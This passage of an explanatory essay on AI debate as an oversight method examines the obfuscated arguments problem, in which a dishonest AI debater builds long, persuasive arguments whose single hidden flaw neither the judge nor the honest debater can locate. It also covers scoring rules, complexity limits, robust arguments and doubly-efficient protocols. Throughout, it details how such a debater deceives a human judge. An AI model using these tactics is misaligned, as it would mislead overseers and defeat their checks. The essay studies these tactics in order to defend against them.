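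In the example of counting over a large range, the honest debater has no such knowledge. The dishonest debater's figures for the two halves add up to its total, and nobody can count either half. Any copy can work out the claimed count for a small interval by repeating the split up to 20 times, using two estimates from the heuristic each time. If the heuristic always gives the same estimate for the same interval, all the copies will reach the same figures. The debater has then committed itself, without writing them down, to more than a million counts that all add up even though about eight of them are wrong.

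### Better questions

Questioning more copies lets the honest debater expose an opponent that answers at random, but copies that all answer as though A and F were true will agree however many there are. Even if the copies cooperated and each named the step it thought most likely to be false, they would be guessing from the same knowledge, so pooling their guesses would reveal nothing that a single copy doesn't know. Extra copies help if each one checks part of the argument, but then the gain comes from the extra computation, and the amount needed grows with the number of steps.

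The judge could ask more directly whether the debater believes its own conclusion. It does not, so a truthful answer would settle the debate, but the debater can lie. Every copy can answer "yes" without having to remember anything new, because the debater has defended the conclusion from the start. The only evidence of the lie is that the conclusion is false, which is what the judge is trying to find out. The debater can also say truthfully that it doesn't know of any particular false step.

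The honest debater might instead demand support for every step. In the logic tree, the opponent can respond by splitting each step again, which makes the argument longer but still leaves exactly one error in it.

A reader commenting on Barnes and Christiano's writeup suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge can understand. The honest debater could then quote any unsupported passage and ask for the sentences that support it. Barnes agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full, and debate was supposed to handle longer ones.

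### Conditional probabilities

The most promising questions ask for probabilities, since these might preserve the honest debater's certainty that the argument as a whole fails.

Barnes and Christiano had already changed how the judge scores probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98 per cent while the dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent. If the debater closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater will win 98 per cent of the time. They therefore adopted a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets its best average score by stating the probability it believes, and trained for average score instead of wins.

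Scoring the debaters on the probabilities they give helps only a little against an obfuscated argument. If one of 1,024 steps is false and the debate ends on a random step, the honest debater gives that step a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, and the dishonest debater gives it 99.99 per cent. In 1,023 debates out of 1,024, the step is true and the dishonest debater scores slightly higher. The honest debater does better on average, but only because of the one debate in 1,024 that ends on the false step. With a million steps, the honest debater would score higher in only about one training debate in a million.

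The dishonest debater can avoid even this loss by giving the same probability for each step as its opponent. If each of 1,024 steps has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false, the probability that all of them are true can be anything from 0 to about 99.9 per cent. It is 0 if exactly one step is false and each step is equally likely to be the false one. It is 99.9 per cent if the steps are either all true or all false. So the debaters can agree on the probability of every step and still disagree completely about the conclusion.

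Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of dependent answers and dealt with it by adding a conditioning rule. When a debater breaks its case into a series of questions, both sides must answer each one assuming that this debater's earlier answers were right. In the logic tree, an honest debater without the rule would give A and "A implies F" a 50 per cent chance each, which leaves out the fact that they can't both be true. Under the rule, it gives A 50 per cent and "A implies F" 0 per cent if A is true. Multiplying the two gives the conclusion a probability of 0, which is what the honest debater believes.

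With 1,024 steps, the honest debater gives the first step a probability of 1,023/1,024. If the first is true, the error must be among the other 1,023, so the second step gets 1,022/1,023, and so on:

(1,023/1,024) × (1,022/1,023) × … × (1/2) × 0 = 0.

The debaters now disagree completely about the last step. The dishonest debater says it is certainly true, and the honest debater says it is certainly false if all the earlier steps are true. It might seem that the debate should go straight to this step.

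The honest debater gives the last step a 0 per cent chance of being true only on the condition that the other 1,023 steps are true, and they probably aren't all true. The last step is very probably true, so a judge who checks it alone will find nothing wrong in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. To test the honest debater's claim, the judge would have to know whether all the earlier steps are true, which means searching the whole argument. If the dishonest debater reordered the steps, the honest debater would give 0 per cent to whichever step then came last, so the figure contains no information about where the flaw is.

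The logic tree shows this. Suppose that A and "C implies (A implies F)" are both true. Then the last leaf, "(C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)", is true exactly when F is true. To decide the last leaf under these assumptions, the judge has to decide whether F is true, which was the original question.

The conditioning rule lets an honest debater express what it knows without contradicting itself, and prevents its opponent from using agreement on each step to defend the whole argument, but it gives neither side new information about the facts. Barnes and Christiano included it in the rules they were using in December 2020 and reported that those rules did not solve the obfuscated arguments problem. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed later, also requires probabilities for several subclaims taken together, but changes which debater has to find an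 error.

### Where questioning does work

Cross-examination is still useful whenever the honest debater can find the flaw once the argument stops changing. It works against equivocation, as in the iceberg debate, against arguments short enough for the honest debater to check every step, and against long arguments whose false part the honest debater can recognise. One version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient protocols uses copies that cannot communicate to answer questions about a long transcript. This works because the opponent can name the step that contains the mistake, and the copies can't change that step after hearing the accusation.

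Questioning also works against made-up detail that is too extensive to keep consistent. Suppose a debater falsely claims to have a timetable for 200 exams in which no student has two exams at once. If the debater's copies make up their answers as they go, two of them will soon put the chemistry exam in different slots. If they all work from one timetable, the honest debater can compare all 19,900 pairs of exams and find a clash. The dishonest debater loses either way, as Barnes and colleagues intended. Questioning fails against the logic tree because one simple policy produces all the answers and checking them takes knowledge that neither debater has.

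The honest debater can also question its opponent about the honest side's argument. In the RSA-2048 example, an opponent contradicts itself if it accepts the primality test's result and both steps of the proof behind the test, but denies that the number has factors. If it accepts the result, it has to reject at least one of the steps. It could say it doesn't know which, but the probabilities it gives to each step being wrong must add up to at least 100 per cent, so it must give at least one step a 50 per cent chance or less of being right. The honest debater can then defend that step in front of the judge. This is a good reason to think consistency enforcement would help in the RSA case.

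Consistent questioning depends on the honest argument being short. If a sound argument has 1,000 steps, the opponent can doubt each step by only a tenth of a percentage point and still reject the conclusion without contradicting itself.

In the interview, Barnes distinguished problems that the team thought it had fixed by changing the rules, such as ambiguity, from obfuscated arguments, which she thought would need "a completely different approach". The logic tree supports her view about consistency rules, because it contains no inconsistency for a better rule to catch. It does not show that every other change to the rules of debate would fail.

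### The presumption that an unrefuted argument is sound

Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, the judge presumes that an argument is correct if the opponent cannot show a flaw in it, so the dishonest debater wins when the honest debater can't find the flaw. Without that presumption, the judge could leave the question open.

Debate needs such a rule because the judge sees only one path through the argument tree. The team's instructions for ending a debate early relied heavily on it. If no objections were left to argue about, the judge was to assume that there were no other obvious objections the judge would probably have accepted. The judge was also to treat any claim both debaters agreed on as true, on the assumption that at least one of them was perfectly honest.

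These instructions leave the honest debater with no good response to an obfuscated argument. It can object to one of the steps, but that step is almost certainly true, and the judge will say so. It can object that the steps do not support the conclusion, but if all the steps were true, the conclusion would be too. If it raises no objection, the judge assumes that there was none to raise. If it concedes that each step is very probably true, the judge has a set of agreed claims that together imply a false conclusion.

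The presumption is reasonable only if the opponent would probably have found any flaw. Suppose the judge initially thinks an argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed. If the opponent would expose a flaw 99 times in 100, its failure to do so raises the probability that the argument is sound to about 99 per cent. If it would expose a flaw only once in 1,024 times, its failure raises the probability from 50 per cent to about 50.02 per cent. Under the rule, the judge accepts the argument in both cases.

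Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that their instructions were wrong about how a judge should respond to missing objections. They reasoned that a dishonest debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning has an incentive to raise any objection that offers a better chance, so whether an objection appears depends partly on how the debate is going. Obfuscated arguments are a more serious reason to doubt the instructions, because the honest debater may raise no objection to a flawed argument even when it is trying its best. The judge could instead reject any argument that the other side claims is flawed somewhere, but a dishonest debater could make the same claim about a sound argument.

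## Why can the judge not simply reject such arguments?

A judge who distrusted every long argument that the opponent doubts would stop obfuscated arguments from winning, but would also stop long sound ones, because a dishonest debater can claim to doubt those too.

Theorists want a game like debate to be complete, meaning that a debater with a correct argument can win, and sound, meaning that a debater can beat an incorrect one. Debate is not sound if the judge accepts every argument the opponent fails to refute, but rejecting every argument the opponent doubts would make it incomplete.

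### The same doubt about a sound argument

In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater says that the number has prime factors but that it can't find them. As Barnes pointed out to Filan, the dishonest debater can reply that the proof behind the primality test contains a mistake, but that the proof is too long for it to find the mistake. Each debater then says that the other's argument fails somewhere and that finding where would take too much computation. Only the honest debater's claim is true, but both claims have the same form.

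The excuse is weak here because the proof is short. Barnes and Christiano worried about longer sound arguments, in which even a few errors would be fatal and a random search would probably miss them. They compared what a judge sees when a dishonest debater doubts such an argument with what the judge sees when an honest debater doubts an obfuscated one.

| | Sound argument, dishonest doubter | Obfuscated argument, honest doubter |
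|---|---|---|
| The arguer's claim | A flaw is unlikely enough to trust the argument | A flaw is unlikely enough to trust the argument |
| The doubter's claim | There is probably a flaw, but I can't say where | There is probably a flaw, but I can't say where |
| The doubter's view of any one step | Very probably true | Very probably true |
| Result when the judge checks a step | True | Almost always true |
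| The conclusion | True | False |

The judge can't see the last row, and the row above it differs only in the rare cases where a check happens to examine a false step.

Suppose that a judge who sees this pattern accepts the argument with probability p. An honest debater with a sound argument then wins with probability p, and an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument wins with a probability of about 1 − p. If the two situations are equally common, the honest side's average chance of winning is

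(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2,

whatever p is. A stricter judge protects honest doubters at the expense of honest arguers, and a more lenient judge does the reverse.

Checking more steps raises the judge's confidence only slowly. Suppose an argument has 1,024 leaves, and the judge thinks it is equally likely to be entirely true or to have one false leaf. After checking 100 random leaves and finding them all true, the judge's confidence in the argument should rise from 50 to about 52.6 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, the judge would have to check 911 leaves and find them all true.

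If the honest debater can convince the judge that its opponent would have found any flaw in the argument, the judge can give the opponent's vague doubt little weight. Barnes and Christiano give three reasons why this may fail. The claim may be untrue, because nobody could have found the flaw. It may be true without the honest debater knowing it. Or the honest debater may know it for a reason that it can't explain in a debate, such as an intuition from seeing many examples.

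### The physics debates of 2019 and 2020

Cryptography has extreme examples of this symmetry. The evidence that it also arises in ordinary reasoning comes from the OpenAI team's 2019 and 2020 debates about *Thinking Physics* problems.

Barnes and colleagues first planned a statistical experiment in which workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, would read many transcripts. They would compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines: accuracy before reading anything, and accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. They dropped this plan, partly because workers rushed, and adopted the target of more than 90 per cent correct judgements instead. They reasoned that judges should almost always be right if honesty has a systematic advantage. They could also test this much more quickly than a small difference from a baseline.

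The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, debaters reliably got right, and no single insight could settle. A question about slinkies was a problem because videos show what the springs do, but the debaters couldn't easily find a convincing explanation of why. In general, the team looked for the easiest questions on which debate should work but didn't. Failures on such questions are informative, but the questions are not a representative sample of what people might ask an AI system.

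In August 2020, Barnes posted *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, which invited outsiders to play the dishonest side against honest debaters trained by the team. She wanted people who were good at physics, argument and deception, and who believed that some dishonest strategy should win. The questions were mostly a few of the harder ones from the early sections of *Thinking Physics*, plus some probability puzzles. Judges from Mechanical Turk would have five minutes to decide the final round. Barnes planned to start with a small pilot and, if nobody found a problem with the debate rules, to recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

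The team also had trouble finding good judges. Workers from Positly, a recruitment service for online studies, judged poorly, which Barnes and Christiano attributed at least partly to inattention or weak critical reasoning. The team then began to require that judges answer five out of five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but knew too little physics to solve the debate problems alone.

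Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 update gives no win rates, so the 90 per cent figure remained a target. Their evidence is a set of argument trees, three of which are arguments for wrong answers to problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node in a tree is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers to the questions below it are supposed to establish the node's own dishonest answer. A tree is flawed if the answers below a node don't support the node's answer, or if some dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw in any of the three trees except by looking at every node, and at all the early splits it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

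The debater builds these trees by adapting the method for the logic tree to ordinary language. Where the logic tree used a statement with an even chance of being true, the debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if its answer is wrong. This makes the argument persuasive, because a judge who finds the answer plausible will tend to find the subclaim plausible too. After repeating this step many times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many substantial false claims that it can easily defend the false answer.

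The tactic does not depend on the structured format. Barnes and Christiano also give examples from free-form debates, including one where one side explained and the other asked questions. They thought the tactic mattered less there, because a dishonest debater can already dodge, equivocate or change the subject.

### How long the honest arguments were

Barnes and Christiano drew two partial trees for honest arguments. One had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The other, for the problem "Three bergs", had more than 20 nodes and reached a leaf in only one branch. So an honest debater may need dozens of steps to justify the answer to a short physics puzzle.

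The "Three bergs" tree also shows that a debater with the right answer can lose at a leaf. The honest side would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one node, because whoever drew the tree hadn't thought enough about which Wikipedia quotations were available to support it. To repair the argument, the honest debater would have had to rebuild that part around all the forces on the iceberg (gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air).

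Disagreements at the leaves were small. In the larger tree, the widest gap was between about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. A dishonest debater could reject a sound conclusion with doubts no larger than this. If a debater gives each of 30 independent steps a 96 per cent chance of being true, it gives all of them together a chance of

0.96^30 ≈ 29 per cent.

This evidence consists of only three dishonest trees and two unfinished honest ones, all from a team that had spent more than a year thinking about debate. A reader of the update asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, and Barnes replied that it had not done so systematically. The reader also wondered whether the finding was specific to physics.

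Barnes told Filan that she would like someone to test whether people can tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. She did not think a positive result would settle the question, because people may be bad at inventing obfuscated arguments and models might become very good at it with training. Her point is fair, but it also means that human debates can't show how common the problem will be for models. Rohin Shah, who summarised the update in January 2021 in the Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, was unsure whether the problem would matter in practice. He thought existing techniques for making models robust might deal with it, but didn't say which.

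### What a proper scoring rule adds

The judge could also make the debaters' scores depend on how much doubt they express. Barnes and Christiano's proper scoring rule does this by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two debaters gave to whatever turned out to be true. The result is measured in nats, and a lead of one nat means that a debater gave the truth about 2.7 times as much probability as its opponent did.

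The honest debater has only a small advantage when an obfuscated argument has 1,000 leaves and one of them is false. The debate ends at a random leaf. The honest debater gives that leaf a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, while the dishonest debater gives it a 99.99 per cent chance.

| Leaf | How often | Honest score | Dishonest score | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 999 in 1,000 | ln 0.999 ≈ −0.0010 | ln 0.9999 ≈ −0.0001 | Dishonest, by 0.0009 nats |
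| False | 1 in 1,000 | ln 0.001 ≈ −6.908 | ln 0.0001 ≈ −9.210 | Honest, by 2.303 nats |

The honest debater's average lead is

0.001 × 2.303 − 0.999 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.0014 nats.

This average lead favours the honest debater, but it is very small. If a debater knowingly gave a false claim a 99 per cent chance of being true and its opponent gave it 1 per cent, the opponent would lead by about 4.6 nats, more than 3,000 times as much. The honest debater's lead is also unreliable. In a run of 1,000 training debates, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none ends at the false leaf, in which case the dishonest debater leads over the whole run. The average lead also shrinks as arguments grow. If an argument has N leaves and the dishonest debater always understates the chance of error by a factor of ten, the honest debater's average lead is about 1.4/N nats.

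Now suppose that the argument is sound and the doubter is dishonest. The doubter gives every leaf a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the honest arguer gives 99.99 per cent, and the leaf is always true. The doubter loses by 0.0009 nats every time. An honest doubter facing the obfuscated argument gets this same score in 999 debates out of 1,000. Over enough debates, the scoring rule rewards honest doubt and penalises false doubt, but the scores differ only in the rare debate that ends at the false leaf.

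These calculations assume that the judge never makes a mistake about a leaf. If the judge wrongly calls one in 1,000 true leaves false, a sound argument will look to that judge just as an obfuscated argument looks to a perfect judge. If the judge does so for one in 100, false alarms will outnumber real flaws by about ten to one.

In the honest physics trees, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest debater at a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. The scoring rule gives a similar figure. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim 99.99 per cent and the dishonest debater gives it 96 per cent. If the claim is true, the honest debater leads by about 0.04 nats. If it is false, the honest debater trails by about 6 nats, because it allowed only a 0.01 per cent chance of error while its opponent allowed 4 per cent. Their expected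 scores are equal when the chance that the claim is true is about 99.3 per cent, so a judge who is 98 per cent sure of a true claim would expect the dishonest debater to score better.

### Possible signs of obfuscation

The judge could reject only the obfuscated arguments if they had some feature that honest ones lacked. Length, the most obvious candidate, does not work because the honest physics arguments were also long. A limit of 20 nodes would have excluded both honest trees that Barnes and Christiano drew.

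A judge who distrusts arguments that depend on every one of their steps would also have to distrust ordinary step-by-step proofs. An obfuscated argument needs this property, since otherwise a single hidden error would not matter. But the honest argument in the RSA-2048 example has it too, and fails if the lemma is false or if the lemma doesn't imply that the test is correct. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments about physics could also depend on a large number of nodes, where an error in any one could make the whole argument fail.

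A more promising sign of an obfuscated argument is that it does not reflect how the debater came to its view. The dishonest debater knows that its conclusion is false and has worked backwards to support it. The judge might ask for the debater's real reasons and reject an argument that doesn't match them.

The judge cannot reject an argument just because it differs from the debater's real reasons, since an honest debater's argument may differ from them too. An expert often reaches an answer through shortcuts and instincts that a layperson has no grounds to trust. In a debate, the expert has to justify each shortcut or replace it with a longer argument. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts can be justifiably 90 per cent confident in an answer far more often than they can, in a reasonable time, write an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check. If the judge insisted on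 the expert's real reasons, the expert could often offer only an intuition, so giving the judge steps to check often means constructing a new argument.

A debater that doubts every step equally isn't necessarily bluffing. A bluffing debater might spread its doubt evenly, while one that has found a problem would be expected to doubt some steps more than others. But an honest debater that knows only that the conclusion is false, and can't locate the flaw, has nothing better to report than an even spread. The reader who asked about outside experts noticed this pattern in the honest debater's probabilities in one of the physics trees.

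Expert scrutiny is not a reliable test either. Barnes and Christiano noted that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

### Debating whether the argument is suspicious

The same reader proposed that the honest debater could respond to an obfuscated argument by starting a debate about whether it was obfuscated. The debater would try to show that a false step would be hard to find in that kind of argument, rather than keep looking for one.

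The team had already changed the rules to deal with arguments whose claims were all true but misleading together. Every round included the question of which answer was better, given everything both sides had said in that round, and a debater could make this question the subject of the next round. Barnes also told Filan that debaters could argue about whether a claim relied on a dubious persuasive technique, that monitors could watch for anything suspicious, and that the rules could ban particular styles of argument.

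The proposal should work for RSA-2048, where the honest debater can explain why a mistake in its proof would be much easier to find than a factor.

Barnes agreed that a debate of this kind was the obvious next step, but doubted it would be enough. In her view, an obfuscated argument only has to look acceptable to the judge. An expert may well find it suspicious, but that helps only if the expert can explain why. The expert may have only a feeling, built up over many physics problems, that one approach will make things "messy" and another is cleaner.

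In the interview, Barnes gave the example of two debaters who disagree about how to solve a mechanics problem. One prefers to use the conservation of energy because that has worked more often on the problems it has seen, and the other makes the same claim for analysing the forces. Barnes could form a view because she knew that energy arguments in mechanics tend to be simpler. In quantum physics she would have had no idea which kind of argument was reasonable, and most judges would be in that position for most questions. To check the debaters' claims about their experience, a judge would have to go back over all the problems they had learned from.

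The dishonest debater can also make the accusation first, saying that the honest argument is needlessly complicated and that experienced physicists would distrust it. Each debater then reports an intuition about the other's argument, and the judge can't test either intuition.

Barnes thought that debate would need help from another method for knowledge of this kind. She and Christiano were considering imitative generalisation, which would go through the training data once and turn what a model could learn from it into something people can read, such as a very long set of rules. People, with help from AI systems, would judge how plausible the rules were in themselves and how well they fitted the data. Debaters could then settle an argument about energy and forces by looking up the relevant rules. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that this seemed like the right direction, but that nobody yet had a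 version that looked as if it would work.

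## Which arguments can be trusted when the debaters' computation is limited?

Barnes and Christiano concluded in December 2020 that people can trust a debate only about as far as the debaters could check the argument themselves. They called their earlier hope of establishing exponentially large arguments "overly optimistic". If the debaters run in polynomial time, debate can solve only problems in the complexity class MA, instead of PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination.

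### What the limit costs

The letters MA stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, whom nobody has to trust, supplies a written argument w for a "yes" answer to a question x. Arthur checks w with a polynomial-time algorithm that may make random choices. In the definition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, w has polynomial length and the check meets two conditions:

- If the true answer is yes, some w makes Arthur accept with a probability above 2/3.
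- If the true answer is no, every w makes Arthur accept with a probability below 1/3.

Arthur can repeat the check and take the majority result, which soon makes mistakes very rare. If Arthur made no random choices and no mistakes, the class would be NP instead.

The definition sets no limit on the work Merlin does to find w. A debater can therefore defend an answer that took an enormous search to find, as long as the debater can write down an argument that a polynomial-time checker could read in full. The exponentially large argument trees of the earlier theorems are too big to meet this condition.

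Barnes and Christiano offered MA as an analogy, based on the obfuscated arguments problem, and did not prove a theorem about it.

In the prime-counting debate, for example, a bounded Bob could not tell which half Alice had miscounted if the range ran up to 2^400, because no known method lets a computer count the primes in so large a range.

Debate was meant to favour the correct answer whenever a model can efficiently find it. Under the MA limit, it falls short whenever a model can find an answer quickly but cannot produce a manageable argument for it in terms people understand. Barnes and Christiano describe a case in which the model has learned concepts that let it answer the question but don't help it find a flaw in an argument built along different lines. Then either every human-readable argument is too unwieldy for the model to search for flaws, or the model could search one but can't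 convince the judge that it could.

They acknowledged that complaining about being confined to MA might sound academic, but they thought this limit had caused serious problems in their debates between people. The problem was still open in 2025, when *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out what developers would have to show before relying on debate, listed a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments among the things still needed.

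The limit also weakens the reason for holding a debate at all. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that if there is enough computation to check every step, both debaters could write out their full proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them.

### Small arguments and robust arguments

Barnes and Christiano thought people could still trust an argument if checking randomly chosen branches would probably expose any fatal problem. This holds if the argument is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion is correct unless the argument contains many flaws.

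Suppose that one leaf in 1,024 is false. A judge who checks n different leaves at random has an n in 1,024 chance of finding it. For a 95 per cent chance, the judge needs

0.95 × 1,024 = 972.8,

or 973 checks, which is nearly the whole argument.

Now suppose that the conclusion can be wrong only if at least 10 per cent of the leaves are false. Each random check of a bad argument then has at least a one in ten chance of finding a false leaf, and the chance that 29 checks all miss is at most

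0.9^29 ≈ 4.7 per cent.

So 29 checks are enough, even for a million leaves. If 1 per cent of the leaves must be false for the conclusion to fail, the judge needs 299 checks, and at 0.1 per cent, 2,995. A 95 per cent chance of finding a false leaf takes about 3/ε checks, where ε is the fraction of leaves that must be false for the conclusion to fail.

An argument can be too large for one person to read but still small enough to check, because the checks can be spread over many training debates. Suppose an argument has one false leaf, and 10,000 debates each end at a random leaf. If the argument has 1,024 leaves, about ten debates will reach the false one. If it has a million, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that any will. This is why Barnes and Christiano expected trustworthy arguments to be small relative to the computation that developers spend on training.

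*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a robust argument may not need a second debater. The paper studies a single untrusted arguer whose computation includes questions for a human judge. The computation is ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of the judge's answers, wherever they occur, never changes its output. Changing an early answer may change which questions come later, so the definition recalculates the later questions before counting further changes.

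Their most efficient protocol for robust computations works as follows:

1. The arguer lists every question the computation would put to the judge, with the answer it expects, and sends a cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It cannot feasibly change an entry later without the change showing.
2. The arguer gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation reaches the claimed output when it uses the answers on a list with that fingerprint.
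3. The judge picks about 1/ε entries at random, up to a constant factor, and the arguer reveals them. The judge answers those questions independently and compares.

If the answers match, most of the list is probably right, and robustness then guarantees that the output is correct. The fingerprint, like cross-examination, stops the arguer from adjusting its answers to the questions it is asked. Commitment is enough here because a false conclusion would need errors in many places, so nobody has to know where they are.

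Robust arguments are hard to find. Chen and colleagues suggest redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes but does little against an arguer who concentrates its false answers on a single step. Suppose an argument depends on all of its 1,024 steps, and the judge would answer each one five times. There are now 5,120 answers, but the arguer can still falsify a step by changing three of its five. The judge would need about 3,200 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the three, compared with 973 checks when each step has only one answer. To be robust, the argument needs many separate lines of support, so that its conclusion fails only if most of them fail together.

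Many important tasks lack this property. Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivated their work with a long legal contract, in which a single misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, and Chen and colleagues reuse the example. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method with one arguer can efficiently check every computation that consults a black box, meaning a source whose answers people can see but whose workings they can't. If the output depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check every answer.

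### Proofs that spread their errors

A probabilistically checkable proof is an argument rewritten so that any error affects much of the text. Even a fragile argument can then be checked by reading it in a few places. The PCP theorem, which dates from the 1990s, shows that this is possible for every problem whose solutions a polynomial-time algorithm can verify. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise it, one can efficiently encode the solution so that reading three randomly chosen bits gives a meaningful check.

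Encoding numbers with a polynomial can spread an error across many values. For any ten numbers, we can find the polynomial of degree at most 9 that passes through them, doing all arithmetic modulo the prime 1,009, and record its value at 1,000 points. Two different polynomials of degree at most 9 can agree at no more than nine points, so changing one of the ten original numbers changes at least 991 of the 1,000 values. A reader who compares the two encodings at one random point has at least a 99.1 per cent chance of noticing the change, versus 10 per cent if they compare one of the original numbers at random.

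A probabilistically checkable proof does this for the whole record of a computation, and turns the rule for a valid step into equations that the encoded record must satisfy. Any string that fails very few of the local tests must be close to the encoding of a valid argument. A false claim has no valid argument, so every string an arguer could write for it fails at least some fixed fraction of the tests. If that fraction were one in ten, 29 tests would give a 95 per cent chance of catching the false claim, as with a robust argument.

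Such a proof would defeat an obfuscated argument even if neither debater knew which of its 1,024 leaves was false, because the encoding would still fail.

But the method needs a computation with exact rules. The encoder has to express "this step is valid" as algebra, and the tests evaluate that algebra at points that don't correspond to any question a person could ask. A human judge who can say whether a paragraph supports a conclusion still can't supply the values the tests need. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as a black box, and they note that the PCP theorem is false in general for computations that can query one.

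The encoding must also be at least as long as the argument, because it contains all of the argument's information. The arguer therefore needs a complete argument before it can start encoding. To deny that RSA-2048 has a factor by checking each candidate, it would have to encode a list with up to 2^1024 entries. The PCP theorem greatly reduces how much the judge reads, but the arguer still has to write the whole encoding.

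### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate still requires one debater to write out the whole argument, but it uses a second debater to save human effort. The name means that both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently. In the basic protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, everyone knows the instructions for a computation, and some of its steps ask for a human judgement. One debater writes out the full transcript, predicting what a person would say at each of those steps. The other points to one step that it says is wrong. The judge reads that step and the few earlier entries it depends on, and asks a person at most one question.

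For a computation that takes T steps, their theorem guarantees three things:

- The honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, only slightly more than solving the problem directly.
- The number of human judgements stays constant however large T is.
- The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computation.

For a million-step computation, the honest debater does roughly 20 million basic operations, up to a constant factor, and a person checks one step. This version includes cross-examination, so the judge can consult only selected parts of the transcript. A version without cross-examination also works, but the judge's effort grows with the memory the computation uses.

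An honest debater arguing for the correct answer runs the computation once and writes down each step. To attack a wrong answer, it runs the computation itself and reports the first step where its transcript differs from its opponent's. Every earlier step is correct, so the error must be at that step, and the opponent can't hide it with an obfuscated argument.

People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to human answers that vary at random. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. At one step, a debater excludes a study and predicts that 75 per cent of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If the other debater objects, the judge puts the question to human raters, and the first debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

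This extension of doubly-efficient debate to uncertain human answers also depends on a kind of robustness, because the computation must tolerate small errors. A number K limits how far the final probability can move when the probabilities of the human answers shift slightly. If K is 1, shifting every answer's probability by up to one percentage point moves the result by at most about one point. The number of human judgements grows with K², and the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, T. For a million steps, that square root is 1,000. If an argument fails whenever any step fails, K can be as large as T.

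The constant number of human judgements can also be large. The published protocol sets d to 150K and requires 192 × d² × ln 100 human answers about the disputed step, which is about 20 million when K = 1. A tighter analysis might show that far fewer are enough.

The theorem also assumes that both debaters can predict the human answer at every step, which the paper says may overestimate AI systems' abilities. In a May 2025 post, Irving explained that the complexity models of debate all assume that running the full computation with human judgements would give a safe answer. If people systematically get certain questions wrong, an honest debate will reproduce their error.

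The greatest burden is the length of the transcript. If a model reasons in a thousand steps that rely on learned shortcuts, and a person needs a thousand simpler steps to accept each one, then a transcript that a person can judge has a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a harder case, in which the shortcuts come from the model's training data and the transcript would have to be about as large as that data.

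Recursion can avoid this if the second debater knows which step is wrong. The first debater writes only its thousand steps, the second disputes the wrong one, and the first expands it into a thousand simpler steps, making 2,000 in all. But if neither debater knows which step is wrong, the second may have to examine the expansion of every original step, which brings the total back to about a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore listed obfuscated arguments as future work when they presented the paper.

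A reader had suggested a similar idea to Barnes and Christiano, without the theorem, in which both debaters write out their full arguments in advance. Barnes replied that this "gives us MA, not PSPACE as originally hoped", but thought it was close to how people would run debate in practice.

The same exchange came up again in May 2026, when a forum post called *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* recommended borrowing rules from American competitive debating, where each team sets out its arguments in opening speeches and may not introduce new ones in its final speeches. The rule would address a real problem by stopping an AI critic from saving its best objection for the last turn, when nobody can answer it. A commenter who works on AI debate replied, citing Barnes, that full opening speeches would confine debate to MA. The rule also wouldn't help debaters who can't find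 the flaw in the opening speech.

### Problems the debaters can search

Barnes and Christiano suggested restricting debate to a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws. Deciding which arguments belong to that class is difficult, because a dishonest debater has an incentive to claim that its argument does.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes that the critic test whether the arguer can solve the kind of problem it claims to have solved. In the factoring example, the critic multiplies two large primes and gives the product to a fresh copy of the arguer. If the copy also denies that this number has factors, the critic can produce one of the primes and win. Ordinary cross-examination doesn't test this ability, because it checks only whether the arguer's answers agree with one another.

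The test needs a question whose answer the critic has planted, which the post calls a trapdoor, and the arguer must be unable to tell this question from a real one. Only some hard problems allow this. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles text in a way nobody can feasibly reverse. If the task is to find an input that produces a given output, the critic can pick an input first and compute the output from it. But if the output must have a form fixed in advance, as in the puzzles that secure some digital currencies, planting an answer is as hard as solving the puzzle.

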